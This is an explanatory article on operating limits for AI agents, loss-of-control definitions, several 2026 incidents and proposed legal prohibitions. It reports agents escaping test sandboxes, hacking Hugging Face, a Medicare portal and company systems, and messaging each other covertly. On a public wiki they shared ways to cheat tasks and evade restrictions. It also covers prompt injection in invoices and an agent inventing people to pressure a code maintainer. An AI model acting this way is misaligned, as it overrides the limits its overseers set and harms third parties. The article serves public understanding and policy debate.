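# Operating limits for autonomous AI systems and the regulation of the few companies that build them

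## What an operating limit is, and who sets it today

An operating limit sets what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do, where it may do it, what it may access, and when it must stop or ask a person. These limits matter most for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer), or a bank or shop account. Agents now work for hours with little supervision, and in 2026 several went beyond what their developers had authorised. A few private companies build the models that the most capable agents use. These companies also write many of the limits and decide how much outsiders learn about whether the limits work.

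### From answering to acting

Most people first used language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) through chatbots. A person types a question, the model writes an answer, and the exchange ends. A wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it.

An agent uses the same kind of model differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an agent as a model that developers have configured to plan, reason and use tools repeatedly until it completes a task. The extra software that makes this possible is called scaffolding.

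An agent might handle supplier invoices for a small manufacturer, starting a run whenever an invoice arrives by email. The scaffolding gives the model its instructions, the text of the invoice and a list of tools it can use to search the order records, write to the supplier or prepare a payment. The model produces a request to look up the order. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next request. This cycle of observing, deciding and acting continues until the agent has paid the invoice, rejected it or passed it to a person. Each step builds on the results of earlier ones, so misreading a supplier's name at the start can send money to the wrong account. The model only produces requests, and ordinary software carries them out or refuses them, so an engineer can build limits into that software.

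An AI agent can carry out a task without being told each step in advance. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the ability to work from underspecified objectives among the features that distinguish agents from earlier systems. "Deal with this month's invoices" is such an objective because it leaves most of the task undefined, such as whether dealing with an invoice includes arguing with the supplier about the price.

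### What it can do, what it may do, what it does unasked

People often confuse an agent's capability, permission and autonomy. Capability is what the agent can do, permission is what it is allowed to do, and autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving each step.

The model inside the invoice agent could probably write a persuasive letter asking the bank for a loan. The manufacturer acquired this capability with the model, which learned it in training, but nobody has given the agent permission to use it. The agent's autonomy is a separate choice. Two manufacturers could run the same model with the same permissions, and one could have a clerk approve every payment while the other reads a summary every Friday.

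Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, compare the matter to employment. A member of staff may be perfectly able to do a job alone and still need a signature before doing it. On their account, capability sets a ceiling, and an organisation then decides how far below the ceiling to operate by asking how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could undo it and who would answer for it. A highly capable agent may therefore get little freedom, and a weaker one rather more within a narrow job. (Their scale of "allowed autonomy" combines permission and autonomy, one of several ways to grade limits.)

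The distinction between capability and permission is useful in practice because the two change at different times and for different reasons. A developer can replace the model with a stronger one overnight, leaving it with the permissions the manufacturer wrote for the weaker model, without anyone at the manufacturer having decided that it should have them.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, adds the idea of an affordance, which is a resource or opportunity available to a system for affecting the world. An email account is an affordance, while authority to send from it without review is a permission. The study advises asking whether a task needs an affordance before working out how to restrict it. For example, an agent that processes invoices needs no rules about sending email if it has no email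 account.

### Three places to put a limit

Suppose the manufacturer wants a person to approve any payment above €5,000 before it goes out. It can write that rule into the agent's instructions. This is a stated limit, one that the system is expected to follow. Stated limits are easy to write, and they can cover situations that nobody could list beforehand ("ask if anything looks odd"). But they depend entirely on the model's compliance, and the Australian guidance warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. Stated limits can also fail when the model is following instructions, because it reads both its instructions and the invoice as text. A fraudster can add a line in small print saying that this supplier has clearance for any amount, and the model may treat it as an instruction. Security specialists call this technique prompt injection.

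The manufacturer can instead change the payment software so that it rejects any transfer above €5,000 that lacks a clerk's approval code. The agent can still request such a transfer, but the request will fail even if the agent has a good reason for it. This is an enforced limit, which permissions or other technical means impose regardless of what the system decides. It applies an old principle of computer security called least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires.

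Enforcement is only as good as the settings someone chose. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a hypothetical case very close to the invoice agent. An organisation lets an agent manage purchasing and, for convenience, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts, because the logs show a trusted agent acting within its permissions. A cap on payment amounts is narrower and safer than such broad access, but two payments of €4,900 would pass under it. The software enforces the rule as written, which may not be the rule the manufacturer had in mind. In another example from the same guidance, an agent told to keep a system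 running as much as possible might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.

The third place to set a limit is the law. A legislature could require a human signature on large automated payments, or make the manufacturer liable for whatever its agent pays. A legal limit works slowly and indirectly, because it relies on the manufacturer to rewrite the instruction or tighten the permission for fear of a fine. But the law can also reach the company that trained the model, whereas the manufacturer's settings can't change how that company tests its models or what it does with them in-house.

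### From a minor overstep to a system nobody can stop

Loss of control means that a system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot prevent or reverse the action, or fail to do so in time. This definition covers an enormous range of cases. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, uses a similar one.

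A case from Australia falls near the bottom of the scale of harm. ABC News reported in August 2026 that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

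At the top of the range are scenarios in which humanity dies out. Stix and colleagues looked for an agreed definition of loss of control, failed to find one, and placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales: how many people an event harms and how badly, and how hard it is to interrupt. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. The gym booking belongs here, and so would an invoice agent that overpays a supplier who returns the money.
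- Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. One might imagine agents at thousands of firms making the same faulty payments faster than the banks can block them.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent.

They say themselves that the boundaries are inexact. The scales are arbitrary, with economic impact standing in for severity and persistence alike.

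How much of this range a definition covers matters once it enters a law. A bill that the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 lists, among its loss-of-control scenarios, a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that includes the gym booking. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), concerns humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2026 definition by Bengio and colleagues, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, is much stricter. It requires that the system operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". An official counting incidents might find many in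 a year under the Hawley–Blumenthal wording and none under the 2026 definition. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls loss of control "poorly defined to date", which seems fair.

People can also lose control of an AI system that never exceeds its limits. Suppose the clerk who approves large payments finds that the agent is right for six months and stops reading the requests before approving them. The software still enforces the limit, and a person still approves each payment, but nobody is checking. Researchers call the large-scale version passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions, out of trust or competitive pressure, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss of control, the system itself works around oversight.

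There is limited evidence for the severe end. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They defined loss of control more narrowly than the definition above, as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, and examined only the active, power-seeking kind. They judged it "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the 19 studies scored high on whether its findings would carry over from the laboratory to real use. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the judgement does not cover what agents did in 2026.

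### Who sets the limits now

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws that target them define them by computing power, cost or revenue. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind builds Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Their nearest counterparts in China include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Few others have the computing power, talent and money to compete with them.

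The developer and the customer each set some of an agent's limits. The developer decides through training what the model will tend to refuse, and it may add instructions that the customer never sees. The customer, in this case the manufacturer, writes the instructions for the job and sets the permissions. When a developer uses a model in its own operations, which it may do long before any public release, it is also the customer, and no outsider has a say in the limits unless a law gives them one.

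The law does not yet do much of this. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models improve. They add that most such risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should identify, respond to and report. The European code requires developers to assess and mitigate the same risk. Both largely let the company decide where a particular agent must stop.

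The manufacturer can test its own payment cap in five minutes by trying to send €6,000. It has no comparable way to test a developer's assurance that the model resists text planted in invoices, or that agents inside the developer's own offices cannot reach outside networks. If a company sets and checks a limit in private, the people the limit protects have only the company's word that it holds. Bengio and colleagues report that the public and policymakers know little about how developers safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, and least of all about models in internal use. They also note that some developers are very open and that some secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a general lack of transparency and of standardised safety practices across agent development.

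A developer may also report a wrong result in good faith, because models increasingly behave differently when they can tell a test from real use, and nobody outside the company can notice the error. Inspection also depends on operating limits, since even an inspector with every log a developer keeps could not tell whether an agent had overstepped unless somebody had first written down its limits.

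People who accept all of this still disagree about the remedy. Some want red lines that prohibit certain capabilities, behaviours or uses, whatever the benefit. Others want graded limits that allow an agent more freedom where the stakes are low and its actions are easy to undo. Advocates of disclosure and audit would require the largest developers to reveal their limits and let independent bodies check them. Others want a public authority that can stop a system without its developer's agreement. Critics of concentration think oversight will stay weak while so few companies hold the computing power, talent, money and customers, so they want to spread these more widely. Defenders of voluntary commitments and light regulation answer that developers understand their own systems best, and that heavy rules would quickly become outdated and burden small companies more than large ones.

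## The 2026 incidents: what was crossed and when the public learned of it

Advocates of all these remedies cite the same few events. Between July and September 2026, the public learned that agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had got into other people's computer systems, mostly during tests. What each side can argue from an event depends on which limit should have applied, what the agents did outside it, when the developer found out, and when the public did.

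### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark, or standard test, of whether an agent can find and exploit security flaws on its own. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a program can do and access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's controls should have kept the agents off the internet, and it intends agents to work separately in most tests and training runs.

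The agents overcame both limits. They left each other messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's infrastructure, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including login credentials. An unreleased research model, running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, did most of this. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) recounts that METR's Ajeya Cotra had expected to find a few stray agents but found about 1,200 that had set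 up illicit communication, 700 of which joined the attack.

The date OpenAI learned of the agents' activity depends on which employees' knowledge counts. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and Axios reports that on-call staff let the test continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, the security team opened an incident, rebuilt the service and let testing resume. OpenAI says the leaders handling that response did not know about the board or understand what it meant.

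Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but Fortune (2026) reports that it did so only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's investigators connected the company's agents to the attack on 20 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July. That was ten days after the main intrusion began and about eight weeks after an OpenAI staff member first saw agents online that should not have been.

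Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR, which took no payment, concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so its review did not cover the warning signs of May and June or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI set the terms and gave the investigators a few days in its offices. OpenAI is therefore the main source for the weeks that matter most in establishing when it knew.

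### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent crossed a limit set by another organisation. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent was looking online for figures on public medical spending as part of an internal OpenAI test. It had permission to search the web, but the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

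The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the government said the portal held aggregate statistics, not personal files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests that the incident could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

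Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out a chronology based on documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective search through billions of agent runs. OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there opened the message the following afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, and Albanese told the public on 24 September. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

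The announcement came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days of that delay and the Australian government for the last 14. Like OpenAI, the agency wanted to control the timing. During those 14 days, its head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything "without mutual agreement". He may have had good reason, since his staff were still closing the security hole.

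The known extent of the activity also grew. In September Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agents' visits to three other government sites as entirely normal. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October OpenAI had confirmed its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites.

### The German wiki

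DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language site for programmers that accepts edits from the public. In late August, a group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found more than 15,000 edits there by AI agents. About half the agents used names that pointed to OpenAI. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* made the findings public on 4 September. The agents had been sharing ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide their activity. When a moderator deleted their pages, they created backups.

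The wiki was open to edits, so the main limit at issue was OpenAI's own separation of one agent from another. Von Arx, inferring from outside the company, doubted that OpenAI wanted its agents writing on the open internet at all. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, regarded these as attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputes.

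Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say when the company learned of the activity on the wiki. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the first posts appeared on 24 May, and about 13,000 edits were made in the week from 16 June. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief burst in early July, and he presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down. The researchers concluded much the same, because the activity stopped after visitors linked to OpenAI had come to the site. If they are right, somebody at the company knew 74 days before the public did. Seetharaman and Satter's unnamed sources are less specific about the date, saying that officials had learned of the matter "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. They also say that legal advisers and others resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false.

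According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it resembled ones the company had already shared. The behaviour was similar, but the message board in the Hugging Face affair was on OpenAI's own network, while this one was on a site that other people had to clean up.

### Tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, each beginning in or around a test environment run by Irregular, an outside contractor. Claude models had entered the production systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to stay within an assigned scenario, but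 somebody had mistakenly left them with internet access.

The earliest incident dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, had identified all three cases by the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations three days later, on 27 July. Anthropic informed the public on 30 July, six days after identifying the cases, by publishing *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not detected the intrusion themselves.

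Much less is public about Meta and Google. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Meta's agents, like Anthropic's, hacked into outside systems after mistakenly receiving internet access during a test. Meta had acknowledged this by 26 August and promised more information once it had finished investigating. There is even less evidence about Google. A Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), mentions in passing that a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The report calls this the first known case of its kind, which is wrong if Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April.

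### The British test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before and after release. In July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times on a simulated network, using agents built on seven models. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise, in ten runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35.

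In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

The limit in this incident was largely implicit. AISI gave the agents a task and a simulated network to do it on, but did not tell them to leave real people alone because it did not think models with safety training needed that instruction. Its security staff noticed odd traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI notified GitHub, the code-hosting site where most of the incident took place, before publishing its account. Cyber Daily gives the publication date as 4 August.

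### Seven cases side by side

Dashes mark dates that the published accounts named above do not supply.

| Case | Limit meant to apply | What agents did | Developer or tester knew | Those affected told | Public told | First act to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No internet access; agents kept apart | Broke into servers, 11–13 July | 20 July (early signs in late May) | By 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 5 days; 10 until OpenAI came forward |
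| OpenAI and Medicare | Portal's block on non-public files | Read internal files, 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 97 days |
| OpenAI and DseWiki | Agents kept apart | Over 15,000 edits, from 24 May | Disputed; perhaps 22 June | – | 4 September, by outsiders | 103 days |
| Anthropic and three organisations | Assigned test scenario | Entered production systems, from April | By 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days |
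| Meta | No internet access | Hacked outside systems | – | – | By 26 August | – |
| Google | Test environment | Entered three companies' systems, May | – | – | By late September | – |
| AISI's tests | Scope of the exercise | 19 actions on the live internet, 25–28 July | 28 July | Before publication | 4 August | 10 days |

The last column combines the time taken to find an incident with the time taken to report it, and the two delays have different remedies. Anthropic was slow to find its incidents but quick to report them, so better monitoring would have helped more than a reporting deadline. In the Medicare incident, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell anyone, and a deadline would have shortened the second delay. AISI was quick to do both, but it had staff on hand when the alert came, and the agents had used a channel that its general security monitoring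 happened to cover.

The table also includes only incidents that somebody discovered. Hugging Face detected its intruder itself, and hobby-style searching found the wiki, but OpenAI's chief strategy officer later agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Headlines called these agents "rogue", but Moody objects that the word treats software as a person and obscures the real issues. The people closest to the Hugging Face attack tend to agree. OpenAI said its models were only trying to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's analysis, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously.

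The details largely support them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Many agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they carried on because they had read that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the agents gained no score by attacking another company. Their behavior can be explained without assuming malice or a desire for freedom.

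The agents may still have known about the limit. One of them wrote, in the reasoning text that models produce as they work, that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and went on weighing the goal against the risk. Such text is an imperfect guide to what drives a model. But for anyone relying on stated limits, an agent that recognizes a limit and crosses it for a score is a worse problem than one that never recognized it. Moody, describing agents that sacrificed their own runs to help the others, admits that it is hard to find words for this that do not sound human.

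Another objection is that the people who set up the tests are to blame. It is strongest for Anthropic and Meta, whose agents had internet access by mistake. It also applies to AISI, which stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox and concedes that in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task could not be solved within the rules. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products.

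The publicity theory does not fit the wiki and Medicare incidents well, since outside researchers revealed the first and a prime minister revealed the second. Misconfiguration explains more, but not everything. In some of AISI's runs, the agent had all the instructions it needed for a legitimate solution and overstepped anyway. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, the model concluded partway through that it had entered a real system and stopped on its own. The misconfiguration gave the models an opportunity but did not determine how they used it. The wiki and Medicare agents were also not taking hacking tests, so an assignment to attack systems cannot explain their conduct.

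### Official responses

Australia responded most visibly. Albanese set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long". The taskforce will also consider whether anyone broke Australian law. Marles called the episode unacceptable but described its impact as "relatively minor". These descriptions are compatible, since the files were dull but a foreign company's software had taken them without permission.

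On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear and that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, came instead and opened with an apology. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI was by then reviewing tests going back to November 2025, which cost more than US$500,000 a day.

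Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. He said Anthropic would report any such activity within days. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

Elsewhere, officials have mostly asked for information. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the attack whether it knew of similar cases. Once the wiki became public, Ryan complained that the company had refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but would not say when. As Nolan notes, the EU's AI Act requires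 developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

OpenAI published its own disclosure rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September, together with six new reports of unintended behaviour. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* says the rules allow six business days for a case that is ready to disclose, twelve for one that needs a closer look, and longer for complicated cases, particularly those involving third parties. The Hugging Face, Medicare and wiki incidents all involved third parties. OpenAI had emailed Services Australia about the Medicare breach six days before publishing the six reports, but did not include the breach in them.

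Evidence from the autumn suggests that the famous cases are a small sample. By the time of the hearing, Kwon's company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and most of those organisations have not been publicly named. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against such incidents, has compiled a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents, from many operators, between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. The true typical delay could well be longer, because the ledger leaves out undisclosed incidents. Only 24% of the incidents in the ledger came with a full account of the cause, and 12% with the exact model and version involved.

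## The case for outright prohibitions

Supporters of outright prohibitions regard the incidents of 2026 as warnings that did little harm. The agents broke into servers and read files, but the owners could close the security holes and change the passwords. Supporters fear a failure that nobody could repair. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to act instead of "waiting for another warning shot". He wants them to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at most or all intellectual work.

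The argument runs as follows:

1. Some of the losses that AI could cause are permanent.
2. Where a loss is permanent, waiting for proof of harm is the wrong rule, because the proof and the loss arrive together.
3. A fixed line is easier to verify than a case-by-case judgement, and harder to bargain away.
4. States have agreed on such lines before, for other dangerous technologies.
5. Governments should therefore prohibit, now, the AI capabilities, behaviours and uses that could lead to permanent losses.

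Someone could accept that permanent losses call for special caution and still doubt that a prohibition would work.

### Losses that nobody can repair

Most safety law develops in response to accidents. After an aircraft crash, for example, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, accepts that fines and lawsuits can deal with some harms but argues that they cannot deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of human control, presumably because no court could then enforce a penalty. On this argument, developers should have to prove in advance that a system will not cross a red line.

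The case for a prohibition is stronger when the loss it would prevent is permanent. A prohibition is worth having when p × L is greater than C, where C is the harm the prohibition does, L is the loss it would prevent, and p is the probability of that loss without it. A legislature can lift a mistaken ban, so C consists mostly of delayed benefits, whereas a permanent loss of control would also harm every later generation. If L is 10,000 times C, the prohibition is worth having at any probability above one in 10,000.

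But if L is large enough, almost any p justifies a ban, even a made-up one. Supporters therefore need evidence that the danger is more than imaginable, and there is little evidence for the most severe harms. Uuk and colleagues rated the case for active loss of control only "weakly plausible", based on studies that predate the 2026 incidents. Those incidents strengthen the evidence that agents cross limits, but none caused anything close to permanent damage. Delay can also do permanent harm, since patients may die before a drug that could have saved them arrives. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who wants to ban superintelligence, hopes that AI will bring "medical breakthroughs" and stresses that his bill would leave many systems alone.

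Sceptics can also point out that warnings arrived in 2026, well before any catastrophe, which suggests that society can learn as it goes. Supporters answer that the most dangerous systems may give no warning. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which summarises a closed meeting of experts in December 2025, says that once a system can hide its goals or secure its own survival, the time to intervene could quickly run out. Warnings also help only if somebody notices them, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach.

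The argument that some harms are irreversible justifies fewer prohibitions than its supporters often want. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, examines nine candidates, including bans on self-replication, advice about weapons of mass destruction, defamation, and discrimination. Courts already order compensation and corrections for defamation and discrimination, so prohibiting them outright would need a reason other than irreversibility, though there may be good ones.

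### Banning a use and banning a behaviour

A law can forbid people from using an AI system for some purpose, or it can require that the system never act in a certain way, whoever asks. Suppose the manufacturer from the earlier example wants its invoice agent to pose as a human clerk when it writes to suppliers. A ban on the use would make the manufacturer liable for giving that instruction, while a ban on the behaviour would require the developer to build a model that refuses the instruction and also never claims to be human on its own initiative.

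The World Economic Forum group expects bans on uses of AI to be enforced mainly through penalties after the event, like most laws on human conduct. Bans on AI behaviour may need design requirements and approval before release, as with aircraft. The 2026 incidents show why supporters want bans on behaviour. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, so there would have been no user to punish under a law against using AI for hacking.

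Nearly all existing prohibitions concern how people use AI. The EU's AI Act bans public social scoring, in which authorities rank people by their behaviour, and AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The OECD essay mentions a Chinese rule that comes closer to a ban on the AI system's own behaviour. It requires providers of generative AI to demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. The rule's aim is censorship, but it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as advocates of red lines want for self-replication and weapons.

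### The lines proposed so far

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West, produced an influential list in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
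- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The ban on deception protects the other four, because inspectors could not rely on any test of a system that hides what it can do. The ban on self-improvement would still let a company use AI to build better AI, as long as people approve and take part.

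The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched on 22 September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people supported it at launch, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The call does not specify what the red lines should be. In December 2025, The Future Society, which helped to launch the call, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries to discuss possible red lines. Proposals included banning systems that update themselves while running and prohibiting models from coordinating through hidden channels. The participants did not reach full consensus.

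The deadline is now weeks away, and governments show little sign of meeting it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump used the UN General Assembly in September to repeat his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The experts at the Future Society's meeting had considered US-China coordination a precondition for any universal line on loss of control.

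Mitchell and three colleagues, all then at Hugging Face, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They would accept less autonomous agents but oppose building those that can write and run their own code without human constraints. Because their prohibition is based on autonomy, it could cover a mediocre model left unsupervised but not a highly capable one under tight control. It might not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face seventeen months later, since OpenAI had imposed constraints and believed that they worked.

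The most detailed American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set safety rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. The department could also order developers to disconnect or disable a system.

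Some people at the affected companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an "existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely outcome of the current path.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored that bill, reportedly plans another. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), his Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, until federal safeguards are in place. The bill would also criminalize deploying a model that destroys civilian populations, and employees could face criminal penalties for disabling technical safeguards.

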